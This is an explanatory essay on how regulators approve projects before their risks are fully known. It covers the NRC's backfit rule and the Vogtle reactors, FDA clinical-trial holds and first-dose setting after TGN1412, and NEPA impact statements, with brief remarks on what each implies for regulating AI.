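Suppose the NRC learns that a certain valve fails more often than expected and wants every plant that uses it to install a second one. It would first decide whether this is a backfit, which is a change to a plant, its design, or the procedures or organization needed to build or run it, that results from a new rule or a new staff interpretation of an old one. The second valve would qualify if the requirement came after the plant's protection against backfits began. That protection starts on the day the construction permit is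 issued, for plants with permits issued after October 21, 1985, or on the day the combined license is issued, for plants that have one.

The NRC staff would next write an analysis of how much the change would reduce the risk of a radioactive release, how much radiation workers would receive while installing the valve, and whether the extra equipment would make the plant harder to run. They would also estimate the cost, including that of any construction delay or time offline. The NRC could order the change only if it would substantially increase overall protection and the increase justified the cost.

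The NRC does not have to pass this test in three situations:

1. The plant does not comply with its license, the NRC's rules or the owner's written commitments.
2. The change is necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety.
3. The NRC is defining or redefining how much protection counts as adequate.

The NRC must order a change that is necessary for adequate protection, whatever it costs. If several methods would work, the owner can ordinarily choose among them, but if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost. In an emergency, the NRC can order the change immediately and document its reasons later.

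This line between adequate and extra protection came partly from a lawsuit. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down a 1985 version of the rule because it could have allowed the NRC to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988.

The rule gives owners the right to a reasoned decision, but they still pay for every change the NRC lawfully orders. State regulators usually decide how much of the bill customers have to cover. In its guidelines on the rule, the NRC described backfitting as an expected and inherent part of regulation, to be done only after a formal and systematic review.

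The backfit rule's protection against new requirements starts when the NRC issues a construction permit, even though the permit does not normally approve any design feature. That protection does not settle the questions the permit leaves open, because the rule covers changes in what the NRC requires, and the open questions concern whether the design meets existing requirements. If a company's research on its new fuel turns out badly, the NRC can still refuse an operating license without showing that the refusal is worth the cost.

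Whether a change needs a cost test then depends on how much protection the NRC considers adequate. If it sets that level high, it can order most of the changes it wants without one. If it sets the level low, it has to justify most of them financially, and it may lack the data to do so for a new kind of accident. An AI regulator that promised developers stable rules would need to define adequate protection too, with far less experience of what it involves.

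### Vogtle and its 875 criteria

The combined license was supposed to avoid late changes by settling the design and the tests before construction. Only two reactors, Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have entered commercial operation under this kind of license. They use Westinghouse's AP1000, a design that the NRC had certified in advance.

When the NRC issued the licenses in February 2012, Unit 3 had 875 sets of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. The owner cut these to 398 by asking the NRC to delete some and combine others. By August 2023 the NRC had processed 195 requests to amend the two units' licenses, according to its *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024). More than half of these requests also needed an exemption from the most protected part of the certified design.

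Some of the criteria were much more specific than safety required. One test called for nitrogen, but the plant's nitrogen system was not finished. Compressed air would have worked just as well, but the company had to request a license amendment and an exemption to use it. The coating inside the containment building had to have a dry density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. When one batch measured 99.88, the company had to produce an analysis showing that this was acceptable. Another criterion required inspecting certain cables in their final position before fuel loading, but workers could not install them until afterward. The company also needed amendments for edits to a bibliography, because the whole document containing it had protected status.

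Other criteria were too vague. Several tests had to take place under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but the license did not define these with numbers. For a criterion on controlling access to the site, the company thought it only had to show that the barriers were in place, while the NRC wanted proof that they worked. The company eventually did the tests.

Kelli Roberts, who managed these criteria for the owner, reported a median wait of 184 days between requesting an amendment and getting it. Roberts's recommendations in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation* include removing redundant criteria and speeding up reviews of changes that hardly affect safety. The NRC created a faster procedure for simple cases and let the company make some changes during a review if it agreed to undo them should the NRC refuse the amendment.

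The system did prevent a long wait at the end. The company reported on July 29, 2022 that Unit 3 had met all its criteria, and five days later the NRC gave permission to load fuel and operate. For Unit 4, permission took eight days. This was a real achievement after decades of complaints that legal disputes might leave a finished plant idle.

Plant Vogtle's two new reactors went over budget and opened late. The owners originally expected to spend $14 billion and open the reactors in 2016 and 2017, according to the EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024. AP (2024) put the owners' cost at $31 billion, or nearly $35 billion with the $3.7 billion that Westinghouse paid to get out of the project. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* gives a later estimate of $36.8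 billion.

Customers started paying for the new reactors long before they got any electricity from them. By May 2023 regulators expected Georgia Power, the plant's largest owner, to collect $4.1 billion in advance charges, or $913 per customer (Fortune, 2023). In December 2023 the regulators let the company charge customers for another $7.56 billion and made it absorb $2.6 billion.

The NRC reviewed its own work and concluded that it had caused no unnecessary delay. Part of its evidence is that it usually approved amendments by the date the company had requested, but the company presumably chose those dates knowing how long reviews took. The conclusion is still probably right about most of the delay. Inside Climate News blames wiring problems, faulty components and defective parts from outside factories, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. That year, the owners of two reactors of the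 same design in South Carolina abandoned them half-built.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening the system. For example, the most protected design information would lose its special status once a plant first reached full power. At Vogtle, the agency had to weigh each exemption request against the value of keeping plants identical, but it never rejected a request solely for that reason.

A regulator that writes its tests in advance has to predict which details will matter. At Vogtle, the NRC and the designers often guessed wrong, mostly by including too many details, which caused paperwork and delay.

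### Did sunk costs sway the regulators?

In 1961 Justice Douglas predicted that once a company had spent millions on a plant, officials would find it hard to refuse permission to run it. The NRC and its predecessor have licensed more than 100 power reactors to operate. Byron appears to be the only one a licensing board refused after construction was largely complete, and the refusal lasted about nine months.

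Refusals are a poor measure of strictness, so this supports Douglas less than it looks. The owners of Zimmer and Midland gave up before the NRC had to decide, and others fixed their plants because they expected a refusal if they did not. The NRC also stopped work at a plant that was supposedly 97% complete and kept an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed for six years. Regulators who couldn't resist a large investment would probably not have done either.

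The 1987 change to the emergency-planning rule is better evidence for Douglas. The NRC relaxed the rule while two very expensive plants, Shoreham and New Hampshire's Seabrook, were waiting for licenses because neighboring governments would not cooperate on emergency plans. Seabrook later got its license and has operated since 1990. The NRC had a reasonable argument, since officials probably would help in a real emergency. But the agency probably would not have accepted that argument so quickly if neither plant had existed.

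At Byron, the appeal board gave the company another chance to prove its case. A board worried about wasting a finished plant might do that, but so would a fair board if new inspections had produced relevant evidence. Nobody has shown that Byron was unsafe, so the second hearing may have corrected a false alarm.

A regulator can more easily refuse a permit before anything has been built. In January 2022 the NRC denied an application from Oklo, a startup that wanted to build and run a small reactor in Idaho, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. Oklo had no partly built plant to lose and could apply again.

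Douglas was probably right that regulators would rarely reject a finished plant, but he underestimated how often they would delay approval and make the company pay for repairs. Requiring repairs works tolerably well for reactors because a company can usually reinspect a weld or replace a valve. It would help less with an AI model more capable than forecast, unless the developer had a reliable way to remove the capability.

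### Too lax or too changeable?

Many people in the nuclear industry think the permits were sound enough. They see the main failure as the NRC's repeated changes to its requirements after companies had started to build, which is the opposite of what Douglas feared. A new rule about fire protection or earthquakes could force a builder to redo finished work, and the company paid interest on its loans throughout the delay. One comment the NRC has on file about the quality study for Congress asked for stable acceptance criteria before construction began.

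The economist Charles Komanoff gave this view some support in his 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*. He found that the cost of building US reactors had more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, after inflation, and attributed much of the increase to stricter safety requirements. But he saw the requirements as a response to problems that engineers found as more reactors operated. On his account, the early plants were cheap partly because they were built before these problems were known.

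In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed less of the cost increase to regulation. They found that indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules can raise these expenses too, so the NRC's rules may still have contributed. But they also found that safety regulation explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings, and that workers at recent plants were far less productive than the industry had assumed.

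Vogtle's builders had a certified design and fixed criteria, but the project still cost more than twice the original estimate. Changing requirements therefore cannot be the whole explanation for cost overruns. The certified design left much of the detailed engineering unfinished, so even with stable requirements, the builders would still have been discovering what they needed after work had begun.

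The two complaints are also connected. A regulator that allows construction to start before it understands a design will learn more during construction, and some of what it learns will require changes. It can avoid those changes by asking for more knowledge before it grants the permit, but this delays every project, including those that would have turned out fine. Or it can grant the permit early and leave the company to pay for surprises. The Supreme Court accepted the second arrangement in 1961 on the understanding that companies would risk their own money. In practice, electricity customers on Long Island and in Georgia paid much of the cost.

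## How are untested drugs cleared for human trials, and what happens when the predicted safe dose is wrong?

The NRC decides on a construction permit before the reactor is built. A drug regulator has more evidence, because by the time a company asks to give a new drug to people, it has made the drug and tested it on animals. But people may not react the same way as the animals did.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether an untested drug can be given to people by reviewing an investigational new drug application (IND). It receives well over a thousand INDs a year and lets most of the trials start. Serious harm to the first volunteers is rare, but in a few trials a dose that had looked safe in animals killed people or put them in intensive care.

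### What the sponsor files

US law generally bars companies from shipping a drug that the FDA has not approved. An IND exempts a drug from that ban so that doctors can study it. The current rules, which the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* reproduces, make a sponsor responsible for the research. The sponsor is usually a drug company, but it can be a university, a government agency or one doctor. It has to send the FDA:

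1. A plan for the coming year, including any severe risks that the animal results suggest.
2. A brochure that tells the doctors running the trial what the drug does and which side effects to expect.
3. A protocol for each study, covering who can join, how much of the drug they will get, for how long, and how doctors will monitor them.
4. Enough information about the drug's chemistry and manufacture to establish its identity, quality, purity and strength.
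5. The results of animal and laboratory tests from which the sponsor has concluded that the trial is "reasonably safe".
6. Any previous experience with the drug in humans.

The FDA does not expect complete information at this stage. A first protocol can be an outline, except for the parts critical to safety, such as blood tests. The sponsor can leave the final manufacturing specifications until the end of its research. Like a construction permit, an IND lets work begin before anyone has answered all the questions, but the first step is much smaller, often a single low dose for a handful of volunteers.

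### The 30-day clock

An IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the FDA allows, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. The sponsor does not need a letter of approval from the FDA, but each study needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people. A company seeking approval from the NRC, by contrast, has to wait until the commission acts.

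The default is reversed for trials of emergency treatments that may need to enroll patients who are unconscious and cannot consent. Researchers cannot start these trials without the FDA's written authorization.

A clinical hold delays a proposed trial or suspends one that is already running. Nobody new can receive the drug, and people already in the trial should stop taking it unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. The FDA can put a first trial on hold if the volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors are unqualified, or if the brochure is misleading. It can also do so if the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks. (A further ground covers trials for life-threatening diseases that exclude men or women because they could have children.)

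Much of the FDA's power comes from being able to stop a trial because information is missing. If the sponsor skipped a necessary animal study, reviewers can stop the trial without having to show that the drug is dangerous. If the FDA doesn't object, the sponsor can go ahead without explicit approval.

When the FDA wrote these procedures into its regulations in 1987, some commenters objected to the criteria for a hold and how it would work, according to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. In practice, officials first try to resolve a problem by talking to the sponsor, who might agree to add a blood test or lower a dose. In the FDA's experience, these talks avoid most potential holds. If the FDA does order a hold, it has 30 days to respond once the sponsor has fully answered its concerns.

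### Phases, amendments and reports

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and shows how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug so that researchers can see whether it works and learn its common short-term risks. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and provides the evidence for a marketing application. At that point the FDA's silence is no longer enough, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

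A sponsor that wants to exceed the dose in its protocol, treat people for longer or enroll many more of them has to file an amendment. It can make the change once it has sent the amendment to the FDA and the review board has approved it, without another 30-day wait. People may therefore take a larger dose after very little FDA review, even though the first dose got a month of it. The FDA can still order a hold at any time.

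Sponsors must also report any serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. They have 15 days to tell the FDA and every doctor using the drug. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, they must tell the FDA within seven days. The 15-day rule also covers new animal or laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to people.

Whether a reaction is "unexpected" depends on the brochure. If the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue starts to die, the sponsor has to report it, because the harm is worse than the one listed. The brochure serves as a written forecast, and the FDA learns from these reports when patients' reactions differ from it.

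### Working out the first dose

Before the first trial, somebody has to choose a dose that no human has ever taken. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, summarizes the method in the FDA's 2005 guidance:

1. Find the highest dose that caused no observable harm in each animal species.
2. Convert it to a human equivalent dose, generally by adjusting for body surface area.
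3. Use the result from the most relevant species or, by default, the most sensitive one.
4. Divide by a safety factor, normally at least 10.
5. Consider lowering the dose further if the drug would already have an effect at that level.

The conversion in step 2 is needed because small animals usually clear drugs faster for their weight than people do. The standard formula is:

human dose = animal dose × (animal factor ÷ human factor)

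Both doses are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The factor is weight divided by surface area, about 12 for a monkey and 37 for an adult human.

The best-known failure of this method involved TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero developed to treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. It activated the immune system's T cells by attaching to CD28, a protein on their surface. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg. Multiplying by 12/37 gives a human equivalent of about 16 mg/kg, and dividing by 10 gives a maximum starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero was more cautious and divided by 160, which gave 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

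### TGN1412

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Senn notes in *Ethical and Practical Issues in Phase 1 Trials in Healthy Volunteers* that they got their doses only about ten minutes apart.

Doctors who treated the men reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that all six who received the drug developed a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the chemicals immune cells use to signal each other, and several organs began to fail. All six had been exposed before anyone could see how serious the reaction was. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers. According to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, the two men on placebo were unharmed, and the British medicines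 regulator suspended the trial.

The regulator found that the researchers had followed the agreed protocol and given the correct dose, and it found no sign of contamination. According to the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, the regulator's report did not address suggestions that the researchers should have treated one volunteer at a time. If everyone followed the protocol and six men still ended up in intensive care, the problem was the protocol, which the regulator had approved.

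A separate group of experts, led by Gordon Duff, concluded that the drug had done what its designers intended, but far too strongly. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports the group's view that a drug whose action is specific to one species is inherently hazardous, because other animals will react less. In 2010, Eastwood and colleagues offered a more precise explanation in the *British Journal of Pharmacology*. Some of the human T cells that released the cytokines carry CD28, but the same type of cell in the monkeys does not.

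The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) described this as a difference that animal testing could not reveal. That is probably true of the monkey tests, but experiments in rats had given some warning. Sims reports that a similar antibody, made to fit the rat version of CD28, gave rats swollen spleens and lymph nodes. Nobody had measured how this effect changed with dose. TeGenero's calculation also did not adjust for the possibility that the drug might act more strongly in people than in monkeys.

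### The same drug by the later method

After the accident, a British industry task force that included Sims recommended also working out the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans. The European Medicines Agency included this approach in a 2007 guideline. Sims applies it to TGN1412 in two ways.

One is to estimate how many CD28 receptors the drug would occupy. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg for a 70 kg man. In 2.5 liters of blood plasma, it gives a concentration of about 18.7 nanomolar (nM), a unit that counts molecules in a given volume. The drug occupies half the receptors at 1.88 nM. The share occupied at other concentrations is roughly:

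share occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + 1.88)

At 18.7 nM, the calculated receptor occupancy is about 90%, so the volunteers' first dose covered nearly all the receptors it could reach with a drug designed to activate them. An occupancy of only 10% would require a concentration of about 0.21 nM, roughly one-ninetieth as much, and a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg.

The other way uses human cells in a dish. TeGenero had derived TGN1412 from a mouse antibody that made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per milliliter. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 liters of plasma takes 0.25 mg, or a little over 0.003 mg/kg. This estimate is less certain because nobody knew whether the two antibodies were equally potent.

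Sims takes the lower figure, 0.001 mg/kg. The men had received 100 times that dose, and the older method with its usual safety factor would have allowed 1,600 times that dose.

A later trial suggests that the new estimate was about right. Another company took over the drug and tested it again on healthy volunteers, starting at 0.0001 mg/kg and going up to 0.007 mg/kg. Tabares and colleagues reported in 2014 that none of the volunteers had the dangerous cytokine reaction.

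Sims stresses that the method is not a simple formula, because researchers have to decide how much of an effect is acceptable. Covering 90% of the receptors, for example, may be fine for a drug that blocks them. Researchers also have to know what the drug acts on, so the method gives no protection against harm from an effect they did not know about. The starting dose can also be lower than safety requires, and patients with advanced cancer may then spend weeks on doses too small to help them. In 2016, FDA cancer reviewers led by Haleh Saber concluded that trials of some immune-activating drugs could safely start at higher doses.

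Even a well-chosen first dose only postpones the risk, because researchers have to keep raising the dose until the drug has an effect. Sims suggests splitting each new dose over three days, with 10% on the first day, 30% on the second and 60% on the third, and using the results from each group to choose the next dose.

### Fialuridine

Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, was dangerous because of how long patients took it. In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 15 patients who were supposed to take 0.1 or 0.25 mg/kg daily for 24 weeks. Earlier trials had lasted only a few weeks, and tests on several animal species had not predicted serious liver damage.

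McKenzie and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995 that doctors examined the patients and tested their blood every week or two. In the 13th week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a buildup of lactic acid in the blood. The researchers stopped the trial immediately, but seven patients had severe liver damage that kept getting worse after they stopped taking the drug. Five died, and the other two survived with liver transplants.

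The drug had damaged their mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy. In 2006, Lee and colleagues found a likely reason why mice had not shown this damage. Human mitochondria have a transport protein that can carry the drug inside, but the mouse version of the protein is not found in mitochondria.

The warning signs were harder to recognize because hepatitis B itself damages the liver, and a temporary flare can mean that a patient is clearing the virus. An FDA task force later concluded that researchers had overlooked signs of toxicity in the earlier trials. The Institute of Medicine, which reviewed the case in 1995, was more sympathetic to the researchers.

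The FDA proposed stricter safety reporting in 1994, partly in response to these deaths. Rules from 2010 require sponsors to report an event that is more common among patients on the drug than in a comparison group, even if the event is a known consequence of their disease. But the trial had only 15 patients and no untreated group, so this comparison might not have revealed the problem much sooner.

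### BIA 10-2474

BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. A contractor, Biotrial, tested it on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. The starting dose was 0.25 mg, and single doses of up to 100 mg caused no serious problems. Groups then took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg daily for ten days, also without serious harm.

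On January 6, 2016, six men began taking 50 mg a day. One fell ill on the evening of the fifth day and went to hospital. The next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The man who had fallen ill first died a week later. The other five also went to hospital, and four had neurological symptoms.

The starting dose was not dangerous. But the drug probably blocked nearly all of the enzyme at 5 mg a day or less, so the men were taking at least ten times the dose needed for its intended effect. French experts also criticized the jump from 20 to 50 mg. In 2017, van Esbroeck and colleagues reported in *Science* that the drug also blocked several other enzymes that handle fats in nerve cells, a possible cause of the injuries. If that was the cause, the rule adopted after TGN1412 would not have revealed the danger, because it is based on the smallest effect on the intended target.

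The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017 to cover later doses as well as the first. Sponsors have to justify the highest dose they plan to reach and write down in advance which results will make them stop.

### What limited the damage

After the TGN1412 trial, Duff's group recommended giving a high-risk new drug to one person first and waiting long enough for a reaction to appear before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The group also suggested that drugs affecting the immune system might be better tested first in patients with the disease. According to Applied Clinical Trials, it recommended that regulators get independent expert advice before approving such trials and that unpublished results be better shared.

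Staggered dosing works only if the gap between volunteers is longer than the time the harm takes to appear. In the TGN1412 trial, the ten-minute gap made almost no difference, but a two-hour gap would probably have spared five of the six men. With BIA 10-2474, the first clear sign of harm came after five days, so researchers would have had to keep one volunteer nearly a week ahead of the rest. With fialuridine, they would have needed a gap of three months, and few trials could run that way.

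A stopping rule works only if the people giving the doses learn of the harm before it becomes irreversible. French government inspectors criticized Biotrial for not finding out how the sick man was before it gave the others their doses. The fialuridine researchers quickly stopped giving the drug, but it had already done damage that continued after they stopped.

The most reliable protection in all three trials was their small size. In the groups where serious harm occurred, 27 people took the drugs and six died. If any of these drugs had gone straight to thousands of patients, the same errors would have killed far more people. The volunteers had also agreed to take part, and the harm could not spread beyond them.

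### How often the FDA says no

In a 2016 study in the *Journal of Investigative Medicine*, FDA researchers Lapteva and Pariser examined about 1,400 new INDs that the agency's main drug center had received in one year. The FDA put about 9% of them on clinical hold. Common problems included weak animal safety data, inadequate information about manufacturing, and shortcomings in the proposed doses or monitoring.

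The rate is much higher for some kinds of drugs. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers all 739 INDs for plant-based drugs that the FDA received through 2020. About a quarter were put on initial hold or withdrawn, and the rate was nearly the same for cancer drugs as for others. Counting withdrawals raises the figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the 9%. But plant extracts are also mixtures that can vary from batch to batch, which may make it hard for sponsors to show exactly what they are giving people.

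Clinical hold rates understate the FDA's influence because they leave out trials that sponsors changed after a phone call with the agency. They also leave out drugs that companies abandoned after bad animal results and never submitted. Some of those drugs would probably have been safe in people, just as penicillin is safe for most people even though it can kill guinea pigs.

The record on false clearances is easier to check, and it is good for ordinary phase 1 trials. Emanuel and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2015) studied 394 Pfizer trials of non-cancer drugs. Of the 11,028 participants who took a drug, 34 (0.3%) had a serious adverse event, and none died. Pfizer is large and experienced, so smaller sponsors may do worse.

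### Why the system works although most drugs fail

Few of the drugs that enter trials ever reach patients. An industry group, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, calculated these rates with two partners for 2011 to 2020:

| Step | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.9% |
| Phase 3 to marketing application | 57.8% |
| Application to approval | 90.6% |

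Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9%. In 2019, Wong, Siah and Lo used other data and methods and estimated nearly 14%. On either estimate, a company that starts a phase 1 trial expecting to sell the drug is usually wrong.

The FDA can tolerate this because it does not rely on that expectation. Under its rules, a phase 1 review focuses on the safety of the trial, while reviews of phases 2 and 3 also assess whether the study is likely to produce the evidence needed for approval. If the drug turns out not to work, the sponsor loses its money, but the FDA was not wrong to allow the trial.

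The safety forecast also has to hold only for the next step. Approving a first dose requires good reason to think that a few volunteers can safely take a small amount under close observation, not knowledge of what will happen when 5,000 people take the drug for a year. Each group's results then replace part of the forecast for the next group. An "FDA for AI" would need some equivalent of these small steps, and a way to stop between them.

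Animal tests are useful, but they would be a poor basis for approving a drug outright. In 2000, Olson and colleagues examined 150 drugs that had proved toxic in humans and found that animal studies had shown matching signs for 71% of the toxic effects. Researchers found the other 29% only in people, mostly before the drugs went on sale and at doses they could reduce or stop.

### Moving away from animal tests

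The FDA has begun to replace some animal tests with other ways of predicting a drug's safety. In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that sponsors could use "nonclinical tests", which include computer models and tests on human cells as well as animal tests. In April 2025, the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception, beginning with antibodies. The FDA said that software could simulate how an antibody spreads through the body, and that lab-grown models of human organs could reveal toxic effects that animal tests miss.

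Developing one antibody typically takes 144 monkeys or other primates, which now cost up to $50,000 each, according to the FDA's 2026 progress report. In December 2025 the agency issued guidance that reduces or eliminates six-month primate studies for these drugs. In March 2026 it issued draft guidance on how sponsors can show that a new method is reliable. Sponsors would have to define what the method is for, show that it is relevant to human biology, and document that it works consistently.

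The FDA supports the change by noting that over 90% of drugs that look safe in animals are never approved. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it includes the many drugs that fail because they don't work, which safety tests aren't meant to predict. It is also unclear how much better the replacements are. The FDA says tests on human blood and immune cells can predict reactions like the one to TGN1412, but Vessillier and colleagues, whose paper the FDA cites, concluded that the whole-blood version predicted that reaction poorly.

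On September 21, 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a rule replacing "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout the relevant regulations. The rule does not ban animal studies or change how much evidence a sponsor needs. It is open for comment until December 7 and can take effect no earlier than February 4, 2027, according to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026). The group, which campaigns against animal research, correctly complains that new methods have to pass a validation test that animal studies never faced, although animal studies do have a record of successes and failures going back decades.

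Congress may make the change harder to reverse. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025, and the House passed its own version, the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. The House version would give the FDA a year to replace the wording, but the two chambers still have to agree on one text. Outside experts think the FDA's plan to reduce animal testing has already had an effect, but they expect it to be hard to expand the plan and to get other countries to accept the same methods (Craven, 2026).

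### Getting to the first trial faster

The FDA also wants more first trials to take place in the United States. Its *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that phase 1 trials can take up to two years there and nine months in China. It partly attributes the delay to sponsors sending too much data for fear of a clinical hold. The 30-day default does not make the system fast if companies spend months preparing their applications. In June 2026, the FDA clarified how much manufacturing information a first trial needs, which *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates could save companies 6 to 12 months.

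In September, the FDA (2026) launched a pilot program in which universities, hospitals and research contractors help sponsors prepare their INDs. The FDA reviews each part as it is ready, so it can point out a missing toxicology study before the 30-day clock starts. The outside institutions can only advise, and under the June notice that proposed the pilot, *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), the FDA keeps the power to order a hold.

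The same notice said that sponsors would probably pay the institutions directly once the pilot was over. *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program*, a comment from a research center that opposed the plan in that form, warned that an institution could take a sponsor's money, advise the sponsor on its application, run the trial and operate the ethics board that reviews the trial. The FDA's own reviewers are the main safeguard against this conflict of interest, and they will need to check the animal data and the dose calculation themselves. TeGenero's calculation followed the accepted method and included an extra safety margin, so a reviewer friendly to the sponsor could easily have approved it.

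## What does an environmental impact statement bind anyone to do, and how accurate are its forecasts?

A US federal agency can approve a project even if its own study shows serious harm to the environment, unless some other law forbids it. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, requires the agency to study the likely effects of a major action and publish its findings before it acts. By contrast, the NRC can refuse a license because of an unfavorable forecast, and the FDA can stop a trial.

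NEPA covers the government's own dams and roads, as well as private projects that need federal permission, such as reactors and offshore oil wells. If a project's effects will be significant, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS) that covers those effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, and any resources the project would permanently use up. The agency has traditionally published a draft, taken comments, published a final version and then issued a formal decision.

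Few federal actions get a full environmental impact statement. An agency that isn't sure whether the effects will be significant can write a shorter environmental assessment. For routine types of action, it can skip both documents by using a categorical exclusion. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that about 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were impact statements.

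### The deer of the Methow Valley

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled most clearly on what NEPA requires in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort. In 1978 a company applied to build the resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service prepared an EIS of almost 150 pages, plus 12 appendices, that compared five levels of development. Its staff considered 75 animal species and predicted that 31 would decline and 24 would increase within ten years.

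The valley below was an important winter range for mule deer, with more than 30,000 in the area most likely to be affected. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15%. Washington's Department of Game, commenting on the draft, warned that the loss could exceed 50%. Much of the harm would come from houses that other people built on private land near the resort, and nobody knew how many they would build. The Forest Service described the state's view in the final EIS, and in 1984 it approved a resort for 8,200 skiers at a time.

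Four organizations challenged the approval. A federal appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the damage and, if it could not get adequate information about the deer, an analysis of the worst that could happen. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, because NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

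Stevens still expected the studies to change decisions. He reasoned that officials who have to write down the consequences are less likely to discover them after spending the money, and that publication puts pressure on them. Publication also warns other people in time to act. The county, for example, could use zoning to keep houses off the deer's migration routes. The resort was never built, so the competing deer forecasts were never tested.

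### What does bind the agency

NEPA gets much of its force from requiring the agency to finish its study before it decides. For decades, government-wide regulations also barred steps during the study that would harm the environment or limit the alternatives, so a developer could not clear a forest and then ask for permission to build there. If a court found the study inadequate, it could cancel the approval and stop the work.

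Measures to reduce environmental harm, known as mitigation, are binding only in some cases. Under *Robertson*, an agency must discuss possible mitigation in reasonable detail, but NEPA does not require it to adopt any, so a measure that the EIS only suggests is not binding. The old regulations required agencies to carry out any mitigation they committed to in their decisions. An agency can also bind a permit holder to a measure by making it a condition of the permit.

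The Forest Service's approval of the resort depended on a mitigation agreement with the state and county. Like a reactor's construction permit, the approval left a later decision open, because the company could not start building until the Forest Service had done another environmental analysis and approved a detailed master plan.

An agency may also have to supplement its EIS. The Supreme Court explained this duty in a case about the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon, decided the same day as *Robertson*. The Army Corps of Engineers finished its EIS in 1971 but acknowledged that it needed more studies of how muddy the dam would make the water, according to AASHTO's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) recounts that the Corps predicted in a 1980 supplement that the dam would have no major effect on fish production.

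Opponents then pointed to two new documents, a memo in which state biologists expected more harm to fish and a federal soil survey that implied muddier water. The Corps consulted experts and decided that neither justified a second supplement. The Court held that an agency must keep considering new information after its original decision. It must write a supplement if part of the action remains and the information shows that this part will have significant effects the agency has not already considered. But judges should overturn the agency's conclusion only if it is arbitrary or capricious, and the Court found the Corps's decision reasonable. The Corps never finished the dam, and in 2008 it cut a notch through the structure to let fish pass.

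Under *Marsh*, the agency that made a forecast is also the first to decide whether an error in it matters. The duty to supplement an impact statement ends once the agency has completed the action the statement covers. The Supreme Court applied that limit to a land-use plan in 2004, and lower courts have applied it to permits already issued. If a mine pollutes a river that the agency expected to stay clean, NEPA may not require the agency to do anything. The agency could make the company fix the problem only if the permit or another law gave it that power.

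### California's stronger version

The California Environmental Quality Act, also from 1970, bars state and local agencies from approving a project with significant environmental effects if a feasible alternative or mitigation measure would substantially reduce them. Since 1989, agencies have also had to adopt a program for checking that the developer carries out the mitigation.

Suppose a city's review finds that trucks serving a new warehouse would expose children at a nearby school to diesel exhaust. If the trucks could feasibly take another route, the city must require that route and check that the trucks use it. If serious harm would remain after every feasible measure, the city can still approve the warehouse, but it must explain in writing why the benefits outweigh the harm.

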